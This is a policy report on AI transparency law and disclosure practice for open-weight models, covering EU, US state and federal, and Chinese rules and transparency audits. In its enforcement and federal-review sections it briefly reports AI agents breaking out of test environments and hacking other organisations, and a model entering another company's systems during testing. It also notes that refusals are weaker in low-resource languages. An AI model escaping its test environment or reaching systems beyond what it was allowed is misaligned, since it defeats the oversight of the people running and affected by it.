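| Stages and methods of training, and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, including models that generated it | Yes | Yes | No |
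| Checks for illegal or unsuitable data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Precise figure | Range | Range |
| Computing used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The base-model field goes to all three audiences, and a developer who merged several models would have to list each of them. If the code had covered the Rio 3.5 release, downstream developers would have been entitled to see Nex-AGI's model named there. The city later claimed that it had also trained the model on a stronger model's outputs. That would belong in the field on how the provider obtained its data, which only authorities see.

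The authenticity field is harder to understand. The form requires providers to give the hash to authorities, "where available", but not to downstream developers, who are the people most likely to download a tampered copy. Providers may publish the hash, and the code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation, but the form doesn't require them to make the hash public.

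The account of the training process also goes only to authorities. The form recommends about 400 words, too few to describe Apertus 1.5's fine-tuning in full. Its example answer covers pretraining in one sentence and preference training "to align the model with human values" in another. A regulator reading an answer that short would know that safety training had taken place but could say little about its quality.

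### Two models from one developer

Suppose that the company behind Alder-8B is French and trained the model from scratch. It now releases Alder-400B, a larger model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger model took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. The company releases both models free of charge under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, with full instructions for use. It has signed the code of practice.

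| | Alder-8B | Alder-400B |
|---|---|---|
| Must publish | Summary of training content; to keep the exemption, also the weights, architecture and usage information | Summary of training content; contact details for requesting documentation |
| Must give downstream developers | Nothing further | The form's fields for them, and other necessary information on request |
| Must send the Commission unprompted | Nothing | Notice of passing the threshold; reports of serious incidents |
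| Must have ready for authorities | Copyright policy | Copyright policy; technical documentation under both sections of Annex XI |
| May withhold from the public | The training data, the fine-tuning examples, and any account of the training process, safety training or test results | The same material, although authorities can obtain the descriptions and test results |

The public is entitled to almost the same information about both models. For Alder-400B, the company must also document how it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and what its tests showed, and the AI Office can ask to see this account. The company does not have to write one for Alder-8B. The Commission can still ask for whatever it needs to check the copyright policy and the summary, but this is a much narrower inquiry.

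If the company had licensed Alder-8B for research only, it would have lost the exemption and had to produce the technical file under Section 1 and the information for downstream developers. It still would not have had to produce the detailed description of its safety training.

The company also has duties for Alder-400B beyond disclosure, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks and protecting the model against theft. Protection against theft matters before release but does little once the company has published the weights.

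Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so even the public summary for many older open-weight models may not appear until 2027. Developers don't have to retrain these models, and if they no longer have some of the information about the training data, they can explain the gap in the summary and the copyright policy.

### Enforcement since August 2026

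The Commission could not fine anyone under this chapter for the first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm WSGR, explains that the Commission can now also demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the underlying rules or for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request.

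The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a closed model can comply by switching off the service, but withdrawing an open-weight model doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

Companies that build on a model can file a complaint with the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules. These companies are among the most likely to notice an inadequate disclosure. Competitors don't have this right, although a competitor, Nex-AGI, exposed the false account of Rio 3.5.

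The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they don't suffice. In October 2026 the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

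Those inquiries concern the behaviour of closed models during testing. No reported case has examined whether an open-weight developer's training summary was accurate or whether its licence qualified for the exemption. Until one does, developers have only the Commission's non-binding guidelines to go by and little idea how strictly the Commission will apply them.

### California and New York

The American state laws aim at catastrophic risk from the largest developers. The main rules outside the EU compare with Article 53 as follows.

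| Rule | Who it covers | Treatment of open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models, usually above 10²³ operations | Partial exemption, lost for systemic-risk models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No exemption | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
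| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | No exemption | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal review | Models with the most advanced cyber capabilities | Reportedly excluded | Voluntary; text unpublished as of September 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | No separate treatment | In force since 15 August 2023 |

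Under SB 53, every developer above the computing threshold must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

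California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as launching a chatbot. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The law therefore penalizes false safety claims directly, while Article 53 does so only indirectly. But a developer that misnamed its base model or invented 50,000 safety-training examples would break this rule only if the statement misled people about catastrophic risk. A separate California law, AB 2013,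 regulates the documentation of training data.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act requires large developers to publish similar safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. The future of both laws is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

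Both states set their threshold at ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Alder-400B, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall well below it, so its developer would have no obligations under either law. Both laws would apply to a sufficiently large open-weight model from a company the size of Meta. They would rarely apply to university laboratories or start-ups, and they don't cover people who fine-tune small models.

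### The US federal review

President Trump set up the federal review on 2 June 2026 through *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must maintain a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide which scores make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

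In August, White House officials showed companies the framework for these reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it would not apply to open-weight models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. Nobody outside the process could therefore check the reported exemption against the text.

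Accounts differ on whose models are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. The state news agency Xinhua's report, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), also refers to American open-weight models, but adds that only closed US models with top cyber capabilities would go to the government for testing. If so, Chinese open-weight models are outside the review too. Xinhua's sources also said that an open-weight model might need review later if its capabilities jumped.

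MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reads the exclusion as covering Chinese models and objects to the whole exclusion. The article's best example is Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model whose version 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing.

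A reviewer could also remove an open-weight model's safeguards and measure what the model can do without them, which is what a government would most want to know before release. This weakens the usual defence of the exclusion, which is that testing the safeguards is pointless when anyone can strip them out. MacCarthy objects to that defence on the grounds that people can remove safety features from closed models as well, and that this is no reason to omit them in the first place. But MacCarthy overlooks that the operator of a closed model can still monitor its users and cut them off.

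Including open-weight models in the review would not by itself tell their users much, because the review gives officials access to a model but doesn't oblige anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't replace documentation of how the developer trained the model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies made further promises in September by signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no duty for developers that didn't sign it.

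### China

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They set no computing threshold and make no special provision for open weights. A company that publishes weights but offers no such service is largely outside the rules. Many Chinese developers of open-weight models also run a chatbot, though, and have to follow the rules for that service.

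In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can require it to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the names of registered services but not the underlying files.

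Since 2024 the regulator has also told companies that build apps on a registered model to show users the model's name and registration number. This creates a small public record of which model each app is built on, and Article 53 has no equivalent for app users. The requirement applies to the app, not the weights, so someone in another country who downloads the same model from Hugging Face may never see this information.

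## How much developers disclose in practice

Most developers of open-weight models are legally free to decide how much to disclose about training, fine-tuning and safety measures. Researchers have studied these disclosures mainly by listing the items a developer could disclose and awarding a point for each one they find in the developer's documents.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One such count, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has covered large AI companies since 2023. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, judging each company by its flagship model. Of the indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing; 30 concern the model itself, its tests and its release; and 36 concern how people use it afterwards.

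Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. Two team members scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. The drop probably exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and made some of the old ones stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for saying only that its language model was capable of "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after pretraining. The companies scored also differed between the two years,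 so the averages are not directly comparable.

Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped publishing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025.

Five of the thirteen flagship models had open weights, and their developers disclosed very different amounts. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the average for all thirteen companies. Writer, which keeps its model's weights private, finished in the top three. Whether a company publishes its weights is therefore a poor guide to how much else it will disclose.

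Companies disclosed least about how they built their models. They earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs, compared with 17.8 of the 36 for use after release. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. The index covered flagship models as of May 2025, before the EU's duties applied, so it can't show whether those duties have changed what companies disclose.

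Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) seems to be the latest edition, and the project's own page lists it as current. The index excludes universities and non-profits, so the developers of Olmo and Apertus, two of the best-documented model families, have no score.

### What developers say about pretraining

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit from October 2026, includes those developers and assesses individual releases. It applies 24 of the index's indicators, all concerning pretraining, to 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is one release or a group of variants that share documentation. The 27 open-weight entries scored 5.19 out of 24 on average, and the 14 fully open ones scored 16.07. The two groups' scores did not overlap, since the best open-weight entry scored 10 and the worst fully open one scored 14.

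Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Islam and Zaman classified an entry as fully open partly because its developer had released training code and data, and several indicators award points for releasing them. The results for individual indicators are more informative.

| What the documents had to contain | Open-weight entries (of 27) | Fully open entries (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| All stages of pretraining | 27 | 14 |
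| Amount of training data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each step in processing the data | 14 | 14 |
| Type and number of processors | 9 | 10 |
| Any models it derives from, or a statement that there are none | 8 | 9 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Proportions of languages in the data | 2 | 0 |
| Largest public datasets used | 1 | 8 |
| Enough information to obtain the same data | 0 | 14 |
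| Computing used, and how the developer measured it | 0 | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and every capability test | 0 | 0 |

Developers of open-weight models usually say how much training data they used but rarely say what it contained. A reader who knows only that a model was trained on, say, 15 trillion tokens knows little about whose work is in the corpus, which languages it covers well, or whether it contains the answers to the tests the developer reports.

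Only eight of the 27 open-weight entries met the requirement on derivation, the requirement that matters most for claims about lineage. A developer that trained its model from scratch could have met it by saying so. Many of the other 19 models may well have been trained from scratch, but readers can't be sure from the documents alone.

### How later releases compare with earlier ones

Islam and Zaman also compared each entry with the next audited entry in its family. The later entry scored lower in 11 of the 24 comparisons, higher in six and the same in seven. Across these comparisons, developers lost 38 indicator points and gained 28. DeepSeek's six entries scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The earliest Llama and Falcon entries each scored 10, and no later open-weight entry matched them.

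A model could lose a point even if its developer hadn't deleted anything, because Islam and Zaman counted an earlier document only if the developer stated in the later release that it still applied. For example, a new model lost the point if its developer kept the same filtering method but didn't mention it. This is strict, but without such a statement a reader can't tell an unchanged procedure from one that the developer has dropped. Islam and Zaman suggest that developers state in each release which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed, a task that might take an afternoon.

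A total can also hide changes in what a developer discloses. The first Llama report listed seven data sources and the share from each, including 67% from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from Wikipedia. The Llama 2 report described its data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. The Llama 3.1 report gave proportions again, but for broad categories: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

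Meta's score rose from 6 to 8 between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. It gained three points for explaining how it had processed the data and one for describing its hardware. It lost one point on disclosing the proportions of languages in the data and another on disclosing whether the data included material from users of its own products. A Finnish company that wanted to know how much Finnish was in the training data would have found the Llama 3.1 report less useful, despite its higher score.

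Olmo's score stayed at 17 from the second generation to the third, though six indicators changed. The Allen Institute for AI gained points for describing its web crawler, the mix of subjects in its data and its hardware. It lost points on the amount of computing used, who provided it and whether the model was derived from another.

Such cases are less common than these two examples might suggest. Of the 13 comparisons in which the total score held steady or rose, only three involved any loss: these two and one from Microsoft's Phi family. The remaining 32 of the 38 losses came in comparisons where the total fell, so a reader who watched only the totals would have noticed that something was missing, but not what it was.

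The audit has several other limits:

- **Selection.** The 41 entries are not a random sample. Nearly all had to have a technical report, which probably favours better-documented models.
- **Scoring.** ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both authors then checked every one. The second author saw the first one's decisions, so there is no independent measure of how often two readers would agree.
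- **Partial disclosure.** Anything short of the full requirement scored zero. Meta stated that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but it got no credit because it didn't explain how it had arrived at the figure.
- **Grouped variants.** An entry got the point if any one of its variants met the requirement, which pushes scores the other way.
- **Timing.** Most entries date from before August 2025, so the audit says little about the effect of the EU's rules.

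Islam and Zaman also gave no credit for information about anything that happens after pretraining, including instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training. They left out most models that were only fine-tuned versions of others.

### Which models people download

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's download history to give popular models more weight than obscure ones. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. That year, for the first time, people downloaded models without disclosed data more often than fully open ones.

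The researchers paid trained annotators to classify the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day, which reduces the effect of software that fetches the same file repeatedly.

The fall is too large to be an artifact of the method, but much of it could have come from a change in which models people download, without any developer changing its habits. Before late 2022, roughly three-quarters of downloads were of small models that classify text or measure how similar two passages are. These models averaged 217 million weights, and many came from research groups that used well-known public datasets. Since then, downloads have moved towards much larger models that generate text, images and video, including those of DeepSeek and Qwen.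 Either way, the typical model that users download now comes with less information about its data.

Disclosure is even worse for large recent releases. Mozilla found no full data recipe for any of those it checked. The 39% in the download figures includes many smaller and more specialised models.

### Recent releases compared

The table shows the audit's results for three recent releases: DeepSeek-V4-Flash (technical report from June 2026), Mistral's Ministral 3 (January 2026) and Olmo 3 (December 2025). "No" means that the documents did not meet the full requirement, though they may have met part of it.

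| Disclosure about pretraining | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ministral 3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any models it derives from, or a statement that there are none | No | Yes | No |
| How the developer acquired the data | No | No | Yes |
| Largest public datasets used | No | No | Yes |
| How the developer processed the data | No | No | Yes |
| Amount of data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mix of subjects or sources | No | No | Yes |
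| Stages and objectives of training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Score out of 24 | 3 | 3 | 17 |

DeepSeek and Mistral have the same score but disclosed different things. Mistral's documents show whether Ministral 3 derives from other models, and DeepSeek's give the size of the corpus. Someone checking the licence of a base model would find Mistral's disclosure more useful.

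Olmo 3 did not earn the point for derivation, even though its developer published far more than the other two. A reader can probably establish where training began by studying the released code and checkpoints, but Islam and Zaman gave no credit for answers that readers would have to work out themselves. Most downstream developers would not have the time to do so.

The audit did not cover fine-tuning or safety training, so the table doesn't show what the three developers said about them. The Allen Institute's records for Olmo 3 also cover these later stages, so a reader can look at the examples that taught the model to refuse. A score of three out of 24 for pretraining does not measure how well DeepSeek and Mistral documented those stages.

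A single sentence about training can greatly affect how readers interpret benchmark results, as a still newer release shows. Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December with many benchmark results. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo by 77.9 to 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, but Ergo wins by 65.4 to 58.6 on software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon considers its private tasks the more objective measure because it kept their data out of training.

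That may well be right, since developers can train on public benchmarks by accident or on purpose. But Ergo could also have an advantage on Amazon's tasks if its training data included similar work from inside the company. Customers can't tell which explanation is correct without knowing what Amazon trained Ergo on.

Amazon's Hugging Face page for Ergo lists 598 billion parameters, while Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports 1.1 trillion. Compression probably explains the difference. The page's labels mention a four-bit format, and software that counts two packed weights as one would report about half the true number. The labels also include Amazon's own licence but no base model, dataset or research paper. Such labels are optional, so Amazon may still have disclosed these in its documentation.

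### What the scores measure

A point in either study means someone found a qualifying statement. Neither team checked whether the statements were true, and in most cases they could not have. The first, mistaken description of Rio 3.5 Open would probably have satisfied the indicator on derivation, and Larkfield could earn points for safety-training examples it had made up.

A company can also earn a point in the 2025 index without disclosing much. If it lacks information, it can get credit by saying so and naming the supplier that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company can usually get the point by explaining that. These rules are fair to companies, which can't publish what they don't know or aren't allowed to reveal. But readers may assume that a higher score means a company disclosed more information.

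None of the fourteen fully open entries in the audit earned the point for giving an outside party access to the training data, although anyone can download much of that data for free. The indicator requires developers to name an independent organisation that has access, and apparently none of them thought this was necessary.

The index also weights every indicator equally, which makes the total score less useful. A company gets one point for publishing its organisation chart and one for naming the models from which its own is derived. The second disclosure is far more useful to a user worried about a hidden base model, so checking the relevant indicators is better than relying on the total.

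The scores are still useful for identifying what developers have not disclosed, since in those cases there is no statement to dispute. Scoring may also prompt developers to disclose more. For the 2024 index, companies published new information on an average of more than 16 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored considerably higher than those that did not, which suggests that some low scores reflect a lack of effort more than a wish to conceal information.

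### The missing measurements

Far less is known about how well developers document fine-tuning. In the 2025 index, companies can earn points for listing the capabilities they trained for after pretraining and the safeguards they added at that stage. They can earn more for matching those safeguards to specific risks, reporting how well the safeguards worked, and publishing the code and prompts used to test them. Other indicators cover the main sources of synthetic data and the instructions given to people who write training examples.

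A company could earn all of those points without publishing any safety-training examples or saying how many it used. It also would not have to release checkpoints from each stage, which the Apertus team did. The index covers only large developers, so someone who fine-tunes Alder-8B and publishes the result online won't appear in it.

No published figure seems to show what share of open-weight releases identify their safety-training data, or whether that share is rising. Islam and Zaman did not look beyond pretraining, and the main transparency figure from Longpre and colleagues concerns training data in general. RAND, an American research institute, has reviewed safety evaluations, but test results don't document how a model was trained. Documentation for the far more numerous derivatives on Hugging Face is a separate problem.

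Researchers could close part of the gap by applying Islam and Zaman's approach to fine-tuning. They would need suitable indicators, such as whether the developer names the exact base model, lists the datasets for each stage and says which other models generated the answers.

The work of reading so many documents is an obstacle, and AI agents may reduce it. When Wan and colleagues compared their agent with human researchers on six companies, the agent found information the humans had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found for eight. It did worst on the indicators about how companies built their models, where it missed up to eight items per company and never found more than one that the humans had missed. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the close reading that technical reports require. Their agent ran on a model from 2025, and newer ones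 may do better. Islam and Zaman used a newer model but did not report how often they had to correct it.

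## Whether full disclosure of training data is practical

Developers who decline to publish their training data often call publication impractical, which can mean different things. It may be impossible because the corpus is too big or someone else holds the rights. It may be possible but would expose the developer to lawsuits or help its competitors. Or it may be feasible but pointless, if nobody can learn much from trillions of tokens.

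Some of these objections apply only to releasing the data, not to describing it. In *Training data access*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum argues that making the data available is often hard, for example when a developer has used privacy technology in training, but that a developer can always describe its data at some level of detail.

### Whether developers can publish the data

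A text corpus is small enough to publish. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes. That fits on a few large hard drives, and a gigabit connection could transfer it in about four days. Images and video need far more space, but the developer has to store them anyway to train on them.

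Third-party licences can keep developers from publishing training data, as they did for part of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 data. A developer could avoid such data, but its model would be somewhat worse. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that good proprietary data improves models, and they expect its owners would rarely agree to its publication. Some developers therefore publish most of their data and keep the rest private.

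AB 412, a California bill, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls this practically impossible in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *ai training* page. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works, and some owners register software without showing the code to the public. Mullin is probably right, but a developer can still let people search a corpus without knowing who owns each page.

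Publishing the pages themselves might still infringe copyright, so some developers publish only lists of web addresses. The listed material can later disappear or change licence. The books in RedPajama, a public dataset, are no longer available, and a collection of Finnish news changed its licence. Whoever controls an address can also replace the page with malicious content, and researchers have shown that attackers could poison later models this way. Publishing a hash of each document would let others detect a replaced page but not recover a deleted one. Zingg and colleagues accept such lists as open data only if the lists are precise enough to reconstruct most of the corpus.

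### What publication costs

Publishing the data makes a developer easier to sue. Anyone can search an open corpus for a particular novel, while a claimant against a developer that discloses less first has to show that the novel is in the training data. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data. They add that users could lose access to a model or face claims themselves.

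For a novelist whose work may be in the training data, developers' exposure to lawsuits is the best reason to demand disclosure. Secrecy also protects developers less than they might hope. Researchers have extracted training text from closed models, and a US court allowed the plaintiffs in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* to inspect the company's training data. Voluntary disclosure is unfair mainly to the developers who disclose, because they attract lawsuits that quieter competitors avoid. Requiring every developer to disclose would reduce that disadvantage, though each developer's legal costs could still be high.

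Companies have argued in court that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. xAI, the maker of Grok, argues that California's law on training data gives competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) replies that the large developers all pretrain on more or less everything public, so honest lists of their main sources would look almost identical. The think tank suspects that companies are reluctant to make this obvious.

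Open Future may well be right about the names of websites, though the large developers haven't published their lists, so nobody has been able to compare them. Its reply is less convincing about how developers mix and filter their sources and what data they buy. Those choices take expensive experiments to get right, and competitors could quickly copy them if they were disclosed.

Personal data is a harder problem. The developer can filter out names and addresses, but Zingg and colleagues describe the available filtering methods as imperfect, and models can infer sensitive facts from text that most people would consider safe. Keeping the corpus private does not fully protect anyone, since a model can reveal some of what it learned. But publishing a searchable copy makes the information much easier to find, and people who get a page removed from the web can't remove it from every downloaded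 copy.

Open data can also help attackers. Requests in a language with little training data get past a model's refusals more often, probably because the model has learned enough of the language to answer but not enough to recognise the harm. Someone with the data could see which languages those are, but an attacker with an open-weight model can find them without it by trying a request in forty languages. Developers can use the same information to add safety examples in the underrepresented languages, which experiments suggest reduces the problem.

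### What outsiders can learn from trillions of tokens

No one can read an entire modern training corpus. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, one person would need about 86,000 years of nonstop reading to get through 15 trillion tokens. Automated tools are faster, but they miss problems that nobody thought to look for.

Many questions can be answered without reading the whole corpus, though. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of image addresses that developers had used to train image generators. The publisher withdrew the list and later released a cleaned version. If a company had held the same list privately, outsiders would have had no way to check it. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in Olmo's training data that match the model's answers word for word, so users can see where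 a strange claim may have come from.

Word-for-word searches of a training corpus miss paraphrases and translations, so an author who finds no match can't conclude that the developer never used the work. A match in a model's output doesn't prove that the model was trained on the work, either. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave word-for-word completions of passages they had not been explicitly trained on. A corpus search is still much better evidence than questioning the model.

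### Developers that publish most or all of their data

Besides NVIDIA's Nemotron, three projects show how well the objections hold up in practice.

The Allen Institute published the training data for Olmo 3 despite the size of the corpus and the value of the recipe. Anyone can search the data to check whether it included a particular test question, but users of Llama 4 and DeepSeek V4 cannot do this for those models.

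The Apertus team dealt with copyright and privacy mainly by filtering. In its summary for version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports removing personal information, toxic content and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It applied the opt-outs retroactively, so an owner who objects today can affect the use of pages collected years ago. It also took steps during training to keep the model from memorising text verbatim. However, the team could not disclose everything behind its fine-tuning data, because other companies' models generated many of the answers and those companies have not published their training data.

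Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publishes its data, code and weights. Its developers also post a plan for each experiment before they run it and keep failed experiments public. Outsiders can therefore see the data mixtures the team tried and rejected, which a list of the final training data would not show.

These projects show that publication is possible, but they are weaker evidence that most companies could afford it. The Allen Institute is a non-profit, universities lead Apertus and Marin, and NVIDIA sells the chips that others use to train models. None of them depends mainly on selling access to a model whose recipe is secret, and a company like Mistral or DeepSeek has more to lose from publication.

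### The EU's public summary

Lawmakers have mostly settled for descriptions of the data. The EU requires a public summary, even from open-source developers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's required contents, which cover all stages of training, "including model alignment and fine-tuning".

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
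|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each large one; a general description of the others | Names of the smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images, audio or video | Who licensed it and what it contains |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are already publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
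| Websites the developer crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; dates; types of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |
| Its own users' data | Whether it used any, and which products this came from | The data and its amount |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market; otherwise, information about them | The generated text and the prompts |
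| Anything else, such as examples written by paid staff | A narrative description | The examples |

Small companies can list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The developer must also describe how it respected copyright opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content. If it made the model by modifying another one on the EU market, it must name that model. This makes part of the model's lineage public, which the Act's annexes do not require.

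The size ranges are coarse. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3, pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 2 billion. The developer doesn't have to disclose the proportions of its sources.

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. At most 33 text datasets can therefore count as large, however many the developer used. The list of domains covers only sites that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. A developer that downloads its web pages from Common Crawl has to name Common Crawl but not the sites in it.

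The Commission describes these limits as a balance between the rights of people whose work is in the data and developers' trade secrets. Its AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was used. If a domain is not on the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped it.

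Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) criticises the template for this vagueness. The think tank had proposed a separate list of top domains for each type of data. The Commission instead asks for the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which a developer could read as allowing one combined list. If the training data is mostly text, that list might omit the main sources of images and video. Open Future also objects that a developer could answer the question about illegal content by stating that it used appropriate filters, an answer from which a researcher would learn nothing.

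### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, with no exemption for open-weight models. The summary has to cover twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
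- the types of data points
- whether any of the data is protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

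Shen and colleagues traced how legislators weakened the original bill after industry groups objected, changing "a description" of the data to a high-level summary and precise counts to ranges. The law provides no standard form for disclosures and puts no agency in charge of it. The attorney general can probably enforce it under the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A copyright owner who sues under the unfair competition law has to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, not by the use of the work.

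The first summaries varied in scope and detail. OpenAI posted a short, general document. Google published a single statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item. Shen and colleagues found none of the summaries specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

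A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires developers to describe their training data but does not require them to release it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes describing any data they can't share, explaining how they selected, labelled and filtered all the data, and listing where others can get the data that is public or for sale.

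This requirement allows for models trained on data that nobody should publish, such as hospital records. Zingg and colleagues consider it too loose to count as open data, since outsiders can't search or inspect data they don't have. But it demands much more than the EU or California. No licence or privacy law prevents a developer from describing how it filtered a web crawl, yet none of the releases Mozilla checked met the requirement.

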